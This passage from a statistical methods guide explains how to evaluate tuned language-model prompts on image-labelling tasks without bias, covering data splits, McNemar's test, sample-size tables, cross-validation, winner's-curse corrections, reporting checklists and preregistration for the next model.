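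Splitting by building matters because photographs of one place share features unrelated to cracks, such as the car park's drainpipes. Duplicates cause the same problem. Hu and Tang used ID numbers to keep the 600 questions of their final test out of tuning, and also checked one task for overlapping text.

According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), the split is meant to keep the choice of prompt from biasing the score, not to stop the model from learning the data.

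Keeping development and test cases in separate files does not prevent indirect leakage, in which someone who has seen the test cases unintentionally writes a prompt that suits those cases. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) warn of this in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* and recommend that studies report whether the people who wrote the prompt were blinded to the test data. They also quote a text-only study with a useful design, in which researchers developed a prompt on 20 invented liver MRI reports, tested it on 140 others, and then tested it on 72 genuine reports by 17 radiologists.

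The inspector must also decide in advance how to combine repeated runs. Taking the most common label over five runs gives each photograph a single outcome, right or wrong. Counting a photograph as right if any run was right would be far too generous, because a photograph that the model labels correctly half the time would then have a 97% chance of counting as right. Each run should be a separate request, since earlier answers in the same chat can influence later ones. Repeated runs reduce the noise in the model's answers, but they don't increase the sample size, which is still 100 after five runs on each of 100 photographs.

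### Comparing two prompts on the same images

Photographs that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't help to show which prompt is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the recoveries (wrong before, right now) and the regressions (right before, wrong now). If the prompts are equally accurate, each change is as likely to be one as the other. The test statistic is:

(recoveries − regressions)² / (recoveries + regressions)

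A McNemar statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 12 recoveries and 8 regressions, the statistic is 16 / 20 = 0.8, so the gain could easily be luck. With 16 recoveries and 4 regressions, it is 144 / 20 = 7.2, which is significant (P = 0.007). With fewer than about 25 changes, the exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed, which is 1.2% of the time for 16 against 4.

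The number of images needed depends on the size of the gain, g, and on the share of images whose outcome changes, c. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power), the standard approximation is:

number of images = (1.96 × √c + 0.84 × √(c − g²))² / g²

| Share of images whose outcome changes | Images needed for a 5-point gain | Images needed for a 10-point gain |
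|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 310 | about 80 |
| 20% | about 630 | about 155 |
| 40% | about 1,250 | about 310 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many images. The inspector can estimate c from the churn on the validation set before deciding how many photographs to label for the test. Hu and Tang estimate that the standard error of a measured gain on their 600 questions was 1.5 to 2 points, which is consistent with the 1.8 points that the formula's assumptions give when 20% of outcomes change.

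Scoring both prompts on the same images greatly reduces the labelling needed. If the inspector tested the old and new prompts on separate sets of photographs, detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 photographs for each prompt.

McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, so 630 scans from 100 patients provide less evidence than the formula implies. A paired bootstrap can allow for this. It draws as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, recalculates the difference between the prompts on their scans, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* used a similar method on text, with 4,000 resamples and the same resampled items for every prompt.

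### What a team with 50 photographs can do

The split of 20, 15 and 15 photographs leaves a test set too small to show a significant improvement if 20% of outcomes change. Only three outcomes would change, and McNemar's exact test needs at least six, all in the same direction, to reach significance. Even if the inspector tested on all 50 photographs, about ten outcomes would change, and at least nine would have to be recoveries for the result to be significant, which means a measured gain of at least 16 points.

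The inspector can use all 50 photographs for testing by writing the new prompt without them. The inspector can define the five labels from an engineering handbook, add the answer format, and compare this prompt with the old one on every photograph. The inspector loses the chance to learn from errors, but the score has no selection bias.

If the errors are needed, the inspector can use cross-validation. The inspector sorts the buildings into five groups with about ten photographs each, sets one group aside, refines the original prompt on the other four groups, and uses the refined prompt to label the group set aside. After five rounds, every photograph has a label from a prompt that was refined without it. Each round has to start from the original prompt and repeat the whole refinement, including the choice between candidates, because refining one prompt on all 50 photographs and then scoring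 it group by group would give the same inflated score as before.

The cross-validated accuracy describes the method of refinement rather than any single prompt, because the five rounds produce five different prompts. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, similarly distinguish the winning prompt's score from the accuracy to expect on new data if the tuning were repeated in the same way. The inspector would then refine a final prompt on all 50 photographs and report the cross-validated accuracy as an estimate of how well that prompt will do.

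Cross-validation suits automatic optimisers better than people, because a program can easily start afresh five times. An inspector who has read the errors on 40 photographs will remember them in the next round, so a different colleague would have to do each round.

The uncertainty remains large. If 35 of the 50 labels are right, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 56% to 81%. Trying fewer prompts reduces the selection bias and, with so few labels, helps more than any statistical method.

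### Correcting the score of a winner

A team that has already chosen the best of several prompts on its only labelled images can still correct the confidence interval for the selection. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which widens every prompt's interval until all of the intervals are likely to contain the true scores at once. Suppose the best of the inspector's ten prompts scored 80% on 50 photographs, with a standard error of 6.5 points. An ordinary 95% interval would run from 67% to 93%, and the Bonferroni interval from 62% to 98%.

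Testing ten prompts requires a smaller correction if most of them had little chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) uses this idea in its "zoom" correction, which allocates most of the permitted error to the candidates near the top and very little to those far behind, which were unlikely to win by luck. When one candidate is far ahead, the confidence interval for its score shrinks to the ordinary, uncorrected one. When a few are close and the rest are far behind, the interval is about as wide as a Bonferroni interval for those few alone. It is as wide as the full Bonferroni interval only when no candidate is far behind. The lower end can extend further from the score than the upper end, because a winner's score is more likely to be too high than too low.

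On small image sets, the simple version of the method offers almost no advantage. Its lower limit improves on Bonferroni's only if some candidate prompt trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. On 50 photographs that margin is about 18 points, so a prompt would have to trail by 73 points, compared with only about 7 on 5,000 photographs. A more exact version uses the correlation between the candidates' errors. This can narrow the interval when all the prompts were scored on the same images, but 50 photographs give only a rough estimate of that correlation.

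The method can also list the candidates that might really be the best. On a public leaderboard of chatbots, Zrnic and Fithian found that six models could have had the highest true win rate, while the full correction left nine. For the inspector's ten prompts, the list would include every prompt that scored above about 44%.

These corrections fail when people try prompts informally. The zoom correction needs the score of every candidate, which an inspector who rewrote the prompt over several afternoons and kept only the last version doesn't have. Bonferroni needs only the number of candidates, which the inspector can guess generously. Assuming 100 prompts instead of ten would lower the inspector's lower limit from 62% to 57%. But both methods also assume that each prompt's score is, on average, equal to its true accuracy. That doesn't hold for a prompt written after reading the errors on the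 same photographs. Assuming more attempts can't fix this, so the prompt needs to be tested on new images.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method for teams that do have a second set of images. The team freezes a shortlist of prompts, then repeatedly splits the new images at random, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, and averages the results. The guarantees cover the frozen shortlist but not the search that produced it. The standard weighting hardly favours the better prompts. If one of ten prompts scored 80% and the others 70%, the best would receive a weight of about 11%, and the reported accuracy would be about 71%. That figure estimates the accuracy of a prompt picked almost at random from the list, whereas the inspector will use the best one.

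Another option is to compare the best-scoring prompt's gain with the gain expected from luck. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* did this for 36 prompts that detected toxic comments. It grouped the comments by the identity they mentioned and measured accuracy on the group the model handled worst. In each bootstrap resample, it subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its resampled gain, to simulate a case where no prompt was better than the original, and recorded the largest gain that remained. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points. The best real prompt had gained 1.9 points, so the test gave no evidence that any prompt improved accuracy on the worst group.

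### What to report, and what studies leave out

The MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist, by Park and colleagues, lists the minimum that medical studies of language models should report. The 2025 version has eight categories: the model, how the researchers accessed it, the type of input, any adaptation, how they developed the prompt, how they sent the queries, how they handled randomness, and whether the test data were independent.

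Park and colleagues ask researchers to report a prompt's full text in a form that readers can copy, the reasons for its wording, the number of rounds of refinement and the interim versions. They also encourage researchers to describe prompts that failed. To show why such detail matters, they cite a radiology study in which replacing "Calculate" with "Determine" in a request for a liver cancer risk category substantially changed the output. For models used through a chat website, they ask for the date of use, since "gpt-4o" could refer to any of several versions. They prefer the term "prompt development data" to "training data" for the images used to refine a prompt.

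Two reviews measured how often published studies reported such details. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 studies from leading medical journals. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 246 radiology studies. A dash means the review gives no figure.

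| Detail reported | Ko and colleagues | Suh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 96.9% | 27.6% |
| Date of use | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| Full text of the prompt | 49.1% | 41.1% |
| Number of attempts per question | 15.7% | 22.8% |
| How the prompt was developed | 46.5% | – |
| Reasons for the wording | 15.7% | – |
| Whether test data were used in training or prompt development | 13.2% | – |

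The two figures for model version probably differ so much because Suh and colleagues counted only exact versions. The last row matters most for tuned prompts. In nearly seven out of eight studies, a reader can't tell whether the researchers tested the prompt on the cases they had used to write it.

Suh and colleagues found no improvement after July 2024, when a similar checklist appeared. The share of studies with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence about whether checklists work, because the review ends in December 2024 and many of the later studies must have been under way before the checklist came out. Only 15 of the 82 studies that compared three or more readers, human or machine, adjusted their P values for multiple comparisons.

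A fully reported test can still be unsound, and the checklist leaves out two results that a user of a tuned prompt would want. One is the spread of scores across reasonable prompts, such as the lowest, median and highest of all those tried. The other is the score of the final prompt with and without the role line, "You are a structural engineer". A small effect from the role line will usually be impossible to confirm. If the line changed 10% of the outcomes and truly added two points, confirming the gain would take almost 2,000 images. The inspector should therefore report the difference with its confidence interval, and should not use the test photographs to decide whether to keep the line.

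### Testing several models and prompts

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, show why a single prompt on a single model can mislead. They used 18 models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, and tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing than another's. With the strongest models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those based on human labels. By choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of the prompt, someone could deliberately produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

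They advise researchers to fix the selection criteria beforehand, report every model, prompt and setting they tried, and release the model's labels together with the human ones. They also suggest showing the results for all reasonable configurations instead of one. Choosing the best model on a human-labelled sample reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o. Differences between prompts explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, compared with 21% for the task, so careful wording offers little protection.

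The study used text, and it examined conclusions drawn from many labels rather than the accuracy of each label. The inspector would face the same problem when using the model's labels to ask whether salted surfaces crack more often. For that question, Baumann and colleagues' results favour a smaller set of human labels. With 100 human labels alone, false positives occurred about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without a correction.

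Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) argue in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that testing several prompts is a weaker safeguard if the researcher chooses which ones to show. A result that holds across ten hand-picked prompts may fail on others, and readers can't see the ones the researcher left out.

### Preregistering for the next model

In an ordinary preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to the results. Thomas and colleagues point out that this doesn't work with a language model that is already available, because a researcher can try any number of prompts before registering one. They propose that the researcher settle the prompt on current models, register the prompt, settings, analysis and rules for which future models qualify, and then run the study on the first qualifying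 model released afterwards.

They tested the idea on two text tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and none should have been labelled as AI. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day should have been chosen about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 configurations of prompts and settings, they counted a "hack" whenever models labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. On the next model, the hack disappeared in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They then preregistered their own study, in which six of seven hacks failed on the next model, Grok 4.20.

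Most of the hacks in the diary result were probably luck. Each rate came from 100 pairs of diaries, and random guessing would reach the 53% threshold about three times in ten. In the published results, 44 of the 184 valid rates (24%) reached it. After a hack, the next model reached it again in 12 of 44 cases (27%), hardly more often than usual. Testing on new diaries would have exposed the luck just as well as testing a new model.

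Thomas and colleagues answer several objections:

- A researcher could secretly register many prompts and publish only the one that worked. They reply that this is a problem for all preregistration, and that registries limit it by blocking near-duplicates or making entries public after a delay.
- A researcher could simply wait and use a newer model without registering anything. But four of the six models released after their registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so the protection comes from the commitment.
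- A researcher could register the configuration most likely to succeed. In their tests, at least 60% of hacks still failed on the next model.
- Waiting takes time. In their sample, the median wait for the next model was about ten days.

A real gain from prompt tuning can also be lost when the model changes. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* took four prompts with significant gains on one model and ran them on two others. None of the gains held, and some became significant losses. Such a failure doesn't show that the prompt was useless on the model it was tuned for. Testing on a new model also doesn't fix the problem of reused images. If the inspector scored a new model on the same 50 photographs, the rule about drainpipes could work just as well as before.

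The inspector can apply the same principle to photographs instead of models. If the inspector freezes a prompt in March and registers the plan, then labels the photographs that arrive in April, nobody can have tuned the prompt to them. The April photographs also show whether the prompt works on buildings the inspector has not visited before.
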